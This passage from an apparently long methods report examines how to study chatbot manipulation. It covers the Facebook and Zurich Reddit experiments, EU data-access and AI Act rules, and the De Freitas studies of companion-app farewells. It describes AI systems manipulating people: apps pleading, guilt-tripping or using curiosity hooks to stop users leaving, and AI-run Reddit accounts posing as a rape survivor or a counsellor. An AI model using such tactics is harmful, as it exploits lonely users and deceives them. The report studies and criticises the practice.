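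The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Among other things, they have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based, which for many large platforms is Ireland, decides whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

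The first route has already led to penalties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but no right to change what users see, so it can't replace an experiment. However, the data they can request explicitly includes the results of a platform's own tests of new features, which might answer the question just as well. A bigger gap for research on manipulation is that most companion apps are far too small to be covered, and a general chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it.

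### Consent in the field: Facebook and Reddit

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for one week without asking them. It left out some posts with positive words for one group of users and some posts with negative words for another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as evidence of "emotional contagion". People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The effect was tiny and the researchers measured only wording, so it is hard to know whether anyone felt worse.

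Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. The paper argued that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy when they opened an account, but few people would read a general policy as permission to alter their mood. Facebook didn't list research among the policy's uses until four months after the experiment. Nobody screened out children or people with depression. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, had decided its ethics board didn't need to review it, because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes.

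Kramer, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company wanted to know whether friends' posts made people feel bad or leave the site. He apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused and wrote that the paper's benefits may not have justified that anxiety. The journal added a statement of concern about consent but didn't retract the paper, and Facebook announced stricter internal review of its research. One of the better arguments in Facebook's defence was that it constantly altered feeds for commercial reasons, and people were angry only because this time it had told them. That is true, but it supports asking for consent more often.

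In the second case, researchers at the University of Zurich worked without the platform's involvement. From November 2024 to March 2025, they had AI-operated accounts post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts' personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts. According to a draft summary, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as comments written by humans.

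The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and that people had described painful experiences to someone who didn't exist. They also said that the team had added personalised arguments without returning to the ethics committee. The researchers answered that disclosure would have made a realistic study impossible, that they had checked each comment for harmful content, and that the public needed to know what malicious groups could do with the same technology.

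The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. After the moderators went public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish, so the claim about persuasion hasn't been peer reviewed. The persuasive effect may also be less specific to AI than it seems, since a human who falsely claimed to be a rape survivor might be unusually persuasive too.

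The researchers configured the bots in the Reddit experiment themselves, so it isn't a live audit by the definition used here. Although it took place where people already spend their time, it didn't observe what would have happened anyway. It was closer to a lab user study run outside the lab, without the consent and debriefing that make lab studies acceptable.

### Are live audits ethically easier?

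No single rating, such as the "medium" that Carroll and colleagues gave live audits, can fit all of these cases. The difficulty depends more on whether researchers add something harmful to people's lives than on the setting.

| What researchers do | Ethical difficulty | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse existing exposure | Low to medium | Privacy, and what to do about users in danger |
| Reduce suspected manipulation, with consent | Low to medium | Removing something that people value |
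| Switch people to another existing setting, with consent | Medium | Effects that last after the study |
| Add suspected manipulation, with consent | High | The same harm as in a lab, with less supervision |
| Add it without consent | Very high | Nobody can refuse, leave or be screened out |

These ratings are judgements too, and a particular study can be easier or harder than its rating suggests. Piccardi and colleagues' study falls in two of the rows, since one experiment reduced hostile posts and the other added about 11 a day. The second made consenting adults angrier for a short time, which many ethics boards would accept. A similar experiment that added guilt appeals to a companion app would be harder to defend than a lab version, because a lab participant talks to an unfamiliar chatbot for 15 minutes and then gets an explanation, while the app's user might be alone at two in the morning,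 talking to what she considers her closest friend.

Gauthier and colleagues limited the risk by using a setting that every user could already choose. This safeguard was incomplete because people who switched on the algorithm followed new accounts and kept following them, so returning to the old setting wouldn't have undone the change. A similar study could show participants the accounts they began to follow during the experiment and let them remove any they no longer want.

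Observing users also creates duties to them. If a provider sees signs in its logs that guilt appeals keep lonely users awake, it could learn more by watching for another six months, but it would then be choosing to continue the exposure. Before the study starts, the team should decide how much evidence of harm would make it stop and who has the authority to change the product. If the provider won't agree to that, outside researchers have a good reason not to take part.

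## Choosing a design and combining several

It's safer for researchers to write down the claim they hope to publish and then choose a design that can support it. Often they start with the design they have access to and stretch its result to fit the question they care about. For example, the claim "This app makes its users sleep less" needs evidence about users and their sleep, which even 10,000 conversations between the app and a script won't provide.

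The table below matches questions to designs. The matches were derived for this report from the definitions of the four designs, and others might match some questions differently. Readers can find the row with their question and check that their planned conclusion is no stronger than the one in the third column.

| Question | Best design | Strongest conclusion it permits | Usual overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
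| Could this training objective produce manipulation? | Lab simulation study | It can, if users respond as the researchers assumed | Products trained this way manipulate people |
| Does this product produce manipulative cues, and for whom? | Sock puppet audit with several personas | It gave these personas these cues at this rate during the audit | It manipulates that share of its users |
| Does a given tactic change people? | Lab user study | It changed this outcome in people like the participants, compared with this baseline | The product has this effect on its users |
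| Are actual users being changed? | Live audit with random assignment | This feature changed the users who took part, over this period | The change was manipulation |
| Are actual users being harmed? | Live audit that measures a specific harm, such as lost sleep | The feature caused this much of that harm on average | A small average means that nobody was badly harmed |
| Does the product break Article 5 of the EU's AI Act? | No single design | The evidence supports certain parts of the legal test | It uses guilt, so it's illegal |

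The question "Does this chatbot manipulate people?" covers several rows, so researchers have to split it up before they can choose a design. Several of the overclaims come from answering the question in one row and reporting the result as an answer to a question further down. A team that can't run a live audit can still publish something useful, such as how often an app pleads with lonely personas, as long as the team makes no claim about the effect on people.

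### The harm test in Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A system breaks the rule only if the technique also has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

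| Part of the test | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A manipulative technique | Sock puppet audit, or transcripts from real users |
| Impaired ability to decide | Lab user study that measures what people understood as well as what they did |
| A decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken | Random assignment, in a lab or a live audit |
| Actual significant harm | Live audit, or records of individual cases |
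| Likely significant harm | The evidence above, plus outside research on the consequences |

De Freitas and colleagues write that companion apps' farewell tactics align with legal definitions of dark patterns, and they cite the AI Act's wording on subliminal techniques. This goes too far. A user can read "Please don't leave", so "purposefully manipulative" fits better than "subliminal". More importantly, the experiments provide little evidence about harm, because keeping someone in a chat for 26 more seconds isn't significant harm by itself.

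The harm could become significant if it happened every night. The Act's recitals mention harms that accumulate over time, and the word "likely" means a regulator doesn't have to wait for a finished live audit. But a regulator who argues that harm is likely has to defend each step from the cue to the harm, and a lab study of strangers supports only some of those steps.

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with a similar harm test. The personas in a sock puppet audit matter a lot here, because finding that an app pleads more with declared 15-year-olds than with adults would be relevant evidence. Lawyers could argue about whether loneliness counts as a "social situation".

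Evidence about particular people can be hard to recover. Carroll and colleagues report legal scholar Lauren Willis's point that companies may generate so many versions of a personalised ad that they can't feasibly monitor or retrieve them all. The same is true of chatbots, since every conversation is different. An audit can establish what an app tends to do, but supporting a claim about one user requires that user's transcript.

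### Five studies of one question

The research by De Freitas and colleagues, which consists of a pre-study and four further studies, shows how designs can build on each other. Earlier sections used parts of this research, and the table assigns each study to a cell.

| Study | Sample | Cell | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-study | 25,658 conversations from three sources | None | 12.8% contained a goodbye |
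| Study 1 | 1,200 replies from six apps | Sock puppet audit | Between 0% and 59% of an app's replies were manipulative |
| Study 2 | 1,161 adults | Lab user study | People stayed 42 to 98 seconds after a manipulative reply, and 16 after a plain one |
| Study 3 | 1,160 adults | Lab user study | A curiosity hook worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15 |
| Study 4 | 1,137 adults | None | Guilt made people want to quit the app, but the curiosity hook didn't |

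**The pre-study** examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, because an app can exploit goodbyes only if users say them. The researchers searched for 60 farewell expressions in logs from Cleverbot (an old chatbot), the wellness app Flourish and an earlier lab study. The pre-study has no cell in the grid because the grid only classifies studies of what chatbots do to people.

Goodbyes appeared in 23.2% of the Cleverbot conversations, but only 11.5% and 11.8% of those on the other two apps. In the paper's general discussion, the researchers describe this as "nearly a quarter" of users of three apps, but that fits only Cleverbot, and the figures count conversations, not users. Goodbyes were also more common in longer conversations. The researchers take this to mean that engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, although a longer conversation also has more chances to include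 a word on the list.

None of these logs came from the five apps later found to use manipulative farewells, so we don't know how often users of those apps say goodbye. This matters because all the later studies begin with a goodbye.

**Study 1** supplied the cues and their frequency. The average of 37.4% hides large differences between apps:

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 |
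| Talkie | 114 |
| Replika | 62 |
| Character.ai | 53 |
| Chai | 27 |
| Flourish | 0 |

A count of zero doesn't prove that an app never does something. If none of 200 independent replies contains a cue, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200) at 95% confidence. The two lowest counts came from the two apps where the researchers started conversations through an API. That may be a coincidence, but the test is worth repeating in the apps themselves.

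The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" A friend might say that without manipulating anyone. Without this category, at least 24.6% of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative. The audit didn't vary who the user was, so it can't show whether lonely or young people get such replies more often.

Study 2 tested one real message for each of five tactics. The mildest-sounding message had the largest effect: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who read it stayed 98 seconds on average and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 messages after a plain goodbye. The abstract's "up to 14×" comes from this comparison. The ratio is so large because the control group sent almost no messages, so "about three more messages" gives a better idea of the effect.

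The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative farewell. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people were just being polite. Measures of enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed longer, but curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages.

The goodbye was artificial, though. After 15 minutes the website told participants to send a farewell and offered three to choose from. Some may have been happy to continue, and others may have thought they had to wait for something. Each tactic also had only one message, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

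Study 3 repeated the curiosity hook with a nationally representative American sample, partly because Study 2 lacked one, although the abstract describes the samples in all the experiments that way. The hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked without a longer conversation, though the researchers don't claim the same for guilt.

Study 4 showed people a two-line exchange from an invented app and asked how they would react. Participants didn't talk to a real or simulated chatbot, so the study fits none of the four experiment types. On a scale from 0 to 100, the intention to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the guilt appeal and 43 after the curiosity hook. Participants rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral farewell but didn't hold it against the company. If real users react the same way, complaints and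 cancellations will discourage companies from using clumsy tactics like the guilt appeal, but not from using the curiosity hook, which works best.

Nobody has shown that the apps' own users stay longer because of these messages, or that this harms them over months. The researchers list long-term use, adolescents and psychological harm as open questions. They also don't know whether the developers asked for the behaviour or training produced it unintentionally. A lab simulation study could at least test whether the second explanation is possible.

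### Cases that strain the grid

The grid treats "the system" as one thing, which works for a companion app, where one company usually supplies the model, the interface and the instructions. It works less well when researchers supply some of those parts.

| Case | What is real | What researchers supply | Closest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model with hidden instructions | The model and the people | The goal and usually the interface | Lab user study |
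| Researchers' bots in a real forum | The forum and the people | The bots and their messages | None |
| Altered posts inside a real website | The interface and the people | The posts and comments | Lab user study |
| Researchers' own feed on an open platform | The platform, the posts and the people | The ranking | Between live audit and lab user study |

A useful rule is to ask who supplied the influence being tested. By this rule, a commercial model given hidden instructions, as in Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, still counts as simulated.

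Character.ai makes the rule harder to apply, because users write many of its characters. In Study 1, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the study still audited what the product offers. If they had written and uploaded a needy character, the neediness would have come from them, not the product. They could still have compared platforms by giving each one the same character, since any differences in how it said goodbye would come from the platforms.

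**Bots in a real forum**, as in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, belong to a separate category that Condom-Tibau and colleagues call "in situ field experiments on closed platforms". Researchers do only what any user can do, such as posting, messaging or buying adverts. The setting is very realistic, but the researchers can't control who sees their posts, and they may struggle to meet ethical and legal standards.

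Sometimes researchers can keep the familiar setting without involving bystanders. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi et al., 2026) presents a browser extension that **replaces posts and comments inside a real Reddit page** and leaves the rest of the page as it is. When a participant votes or comments on the altered content, the page responds normally, but the extension sends the action to the researchers and stops it from reaching Reddit. Researchers can therefore show two groups the same page with a single sentence changed, which they can't do by only reranking people's own feeds.

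The researchers tested whether people notice when posts have been altered. Of 219 participants, some saw two authentic posts and others saw altered versions. The researchers warned participants in half of the conditions that the content might have been changed. Ratings of how unusual the pages seemed didn't differ significantly. A further test ruled out differences of half a standard deviation or more, but the researchers chose that limit after collecting the data, and a slightly smaller difference could still matter.

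The comparison also had an odd baseline. The user who wrote one of the two "authentic" posts had deleted it, so the page showed "[deleted by user]" in place of the title, which may have looked stranger than the altered version. Mao and colleagues say each new study needs its own check, and they have not yet reported any results about persuasion.

Manipulation researchers could use the extension to run a more acceptable version of the Zurich experiment. Consenting adults would read AI-written arguments in what looks like an ordinary thread, and nobody else would see the arguments. Participants would still be deceived about whether their votes count, so they would need a debriefing. Another drawback is that recruited readers wouldn't have gone to the forum to discuss a belief of their own.

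**Open platforms** also allow experiments that combine features of these types. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, outsiders can build their own apps, feeds and moderation labels for users to choose from. Condom-Tibau and colleagues call studies that use this "open-platform field experiments". Using real posts and social ties, a team could randomly assign volunteers to a feed that ranks posts by expected engagement or to one that ranks them by what users say they value.

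Such an experiment would show how a kind of ranking affects people, but not how X or TikTok affects them, because it wouldn't use those companies' algorithms. Safety measures can also make the experiment less realistic. In Condom-Tibau and colleagues' worked example on misinformation labels, the app only appears to repost false stories, and it hides participants' new posts from everyone outside the study. Friends outside the study can't reply to those posts, so a participant may be cut off from her real social network without knowing it.

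### What a finer design space adds

Condom-Tibau and colleagues compare seven types of experiment, while the 2023 grid has four. Their controlled-environment experiments correspond closely to lab user studies, and their simulation-based experiments to lab simulation studies. Experiments with browser tools and experiments run by platforms would both count as live audits. Surveys, in situ experiments and open-platform experiments have no clear place in the grid.

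Separating browser tools from platform-run experiments is the most useful change for planning because they differ greatly in how much control they offer and how much they depend on the company.

The survey category also covers Study 4. People who imagine quitting an app provide a different kind of evidence from people who actually quit it, even if both are real people studied to answer the same research question.

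A third gain is experimental isolation, which means that what happens to one participant doesn't affect another. Isolation can fail even when participants chat privately with a companion. After Study 2, a participant posted a screenshot of the farewell on a Reddit forum for the recruitment platform's members, and others joined in. Studies 3 and 4 recruited from the same platform within three weeks, so a few participants may have known what to expect.

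The finer scheme covers only social media and has no separate category for sock puppet audits, the obvious design for finding out what an app says to a 15-year-old. It also leaves out study length because researchers can run most designs for longer. That is reasonable, but length may matter more than most of the nine properties for an AI companion that people talk to for years.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues also find a perfect positive correlation between independence from platforms and reproducibility. This correlation is based on their own scores for six types of experiment, so researchers could still try to design an experiment that has one property without the other.

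The two schemes work well together because a team can use the grid to decide what its evidence is about and the finer scheme to find a practical way to collect it.

### A staged plan for one question

Suppose a team wants to know whether companion apps use emotional appeals to keep lonely people up at night, and whether those people sleep less as a result. Answering both questions would take more than one study, but a sequence of four might be enough.

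**Simulation.** The team trains a small chatbot to prolong conversations with simulated users, some of them lonely, and trains another only to be helpful. It then compares how the two reply when a user says goodbye. The team aims to list tactics to look for and the kinds of user who seem to attract them.

**Sock puppet audit.** Lonely and sociable personas use the real apps in the afternoon and late at night, with both new accounts and accounts that are several weeks old. Each persona sometimes says goodbye and sometimes closes the app without a word. Silent exits matter because about 87% of the conversations in the pre-study contained no recognisable goodbye, so an app designed to bring people back might rely more on notifications.

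In the **lab user study**, participants talk to the team's own bot. After the first five minutes, they can leave whenever they like for the same pay, so they decide when to say goodbye. The bot replies to the goodbye with either a plain farewell or a real message that uses a common tactic, chosen from several for each tactic. The team measures how long participants stay and asks whether they had wanted to stay.

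**Live audit.** With the provider's help, the team randomly assigns consenting adult users to the ordinary app or to a version without the appeals, so nobody is exposed to more manipulation than before. The team records late-night use and sleep for two months.

| Stage | Continue if | Stop or redirect if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Appeals emerge with plausible users | None emerge: take tactics from published audits instead, because real apps may still use them |
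| Sock puppet audit | Appeals are common enough to matter | None appear in 1,000 goodbyes per persona: stop for that app. Lonely personas get no more than others: drop the claim about targeting |
| Lab user study | At least one tactic delays people who want to leave | The study rules out any delay worth caring about: drop that tactic, unless it depends on a long relationship. Debriefing fails: stop recruiting |
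| Live audit | Early results are unclear and no safety limit has been reached | Harm passes the agreed limit: remove the appeals for everyone. Use rises but sleep doesn't change: report influence without the harm |

The exception for long relationships exists mainly because of guilt appeals, which a lab study tests on the people least likely to feel guilty.

The team also needs to put a number on "common enough to matter", and that number depends on the size of the app. If an audit finds no cues in 1,000 independent goodbyes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. That is at most 30 people a day for an app with 10,000 daily goodbyes, but up to 30,000 for one with 10 million, where the team might want a larger audit before moving on.

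If the provider refuses to take part, the team can ask users to donate their chats and keep a sleep diary. It could then describe how often lonely users receive appeals on nights when they sleep badly. It couldn't tell whether the appeals cause the bad sleep or the reverse, so it should limit its conclusions to that description.

### Why frequency times effect isn't the real effect

After the audit and the lab study, it is tempting to skip the live audit and multiply. The results of De Freitas and colleagues make this easy. Five tactics appeared 128, 79, 74, 58 and 50 times in 1,000 replies from the five apps, and in the lab they added about 27, 26, 39, 82 and 47 seconds. Multiplying and adding gives

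(128 × 27 + 79 × 26 + 74 × 39 + 58 × 82 + 50 × 47) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 15.5 seconds per goodbye

The frequencies in this calculation come from software talking to the apps, and the effects come from paid strangers talking to a different bot. Treating the result as an estimate of what the apps do to their users assumes that both numbers would be the same for a real user. The calculation also slightly double-counts replies with two tactics and leaves out a sixth tactic that the lab study didn't test.

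They probably would change, because apps may use more appeals with the people who respond to them. The general formula is

average of (frequency × effect) = average frequency × average effect + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the people who get the most appeals are also the most affected. Suppose 10% of users are lonely, get an appeal at 80% of their goodbyes and stay 300 seconds longer each time. The other 90% get one at 10% of their goodbyes and stay 10 seconds longer. The average frequency is 17% and the average effect is 39 seconds, so multiplying them gives 6.6 seconds per goodbye. The true average is

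0.10 × 0.80 × 300 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 10 = 24.9 seconds

which is almost four times as much. Nearly all of it falls on the lonely group, at 240 seconds per goodbye, so even the correct average would be misleading.

The error can also go the other way. Someone who has read the same plea on fifty evenings may close the app without looking at it. Others may get annoyed and stop using the app, so the appeals would add seconds to each goodbye but reduce the total time people spend with it. Extra time in the app is also a poor measure of lost sleep, because staying five minutes longer at lunchtime causes none, while doing so at 2 a.m. might keep someone awake for another hour.

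The multiplication is still useful for planning, since it gives a rough idea of how large an effect the live audit should be able to detect. The audit doesn't need the multiplication, because it compares outcomes for users with and without the appeals.
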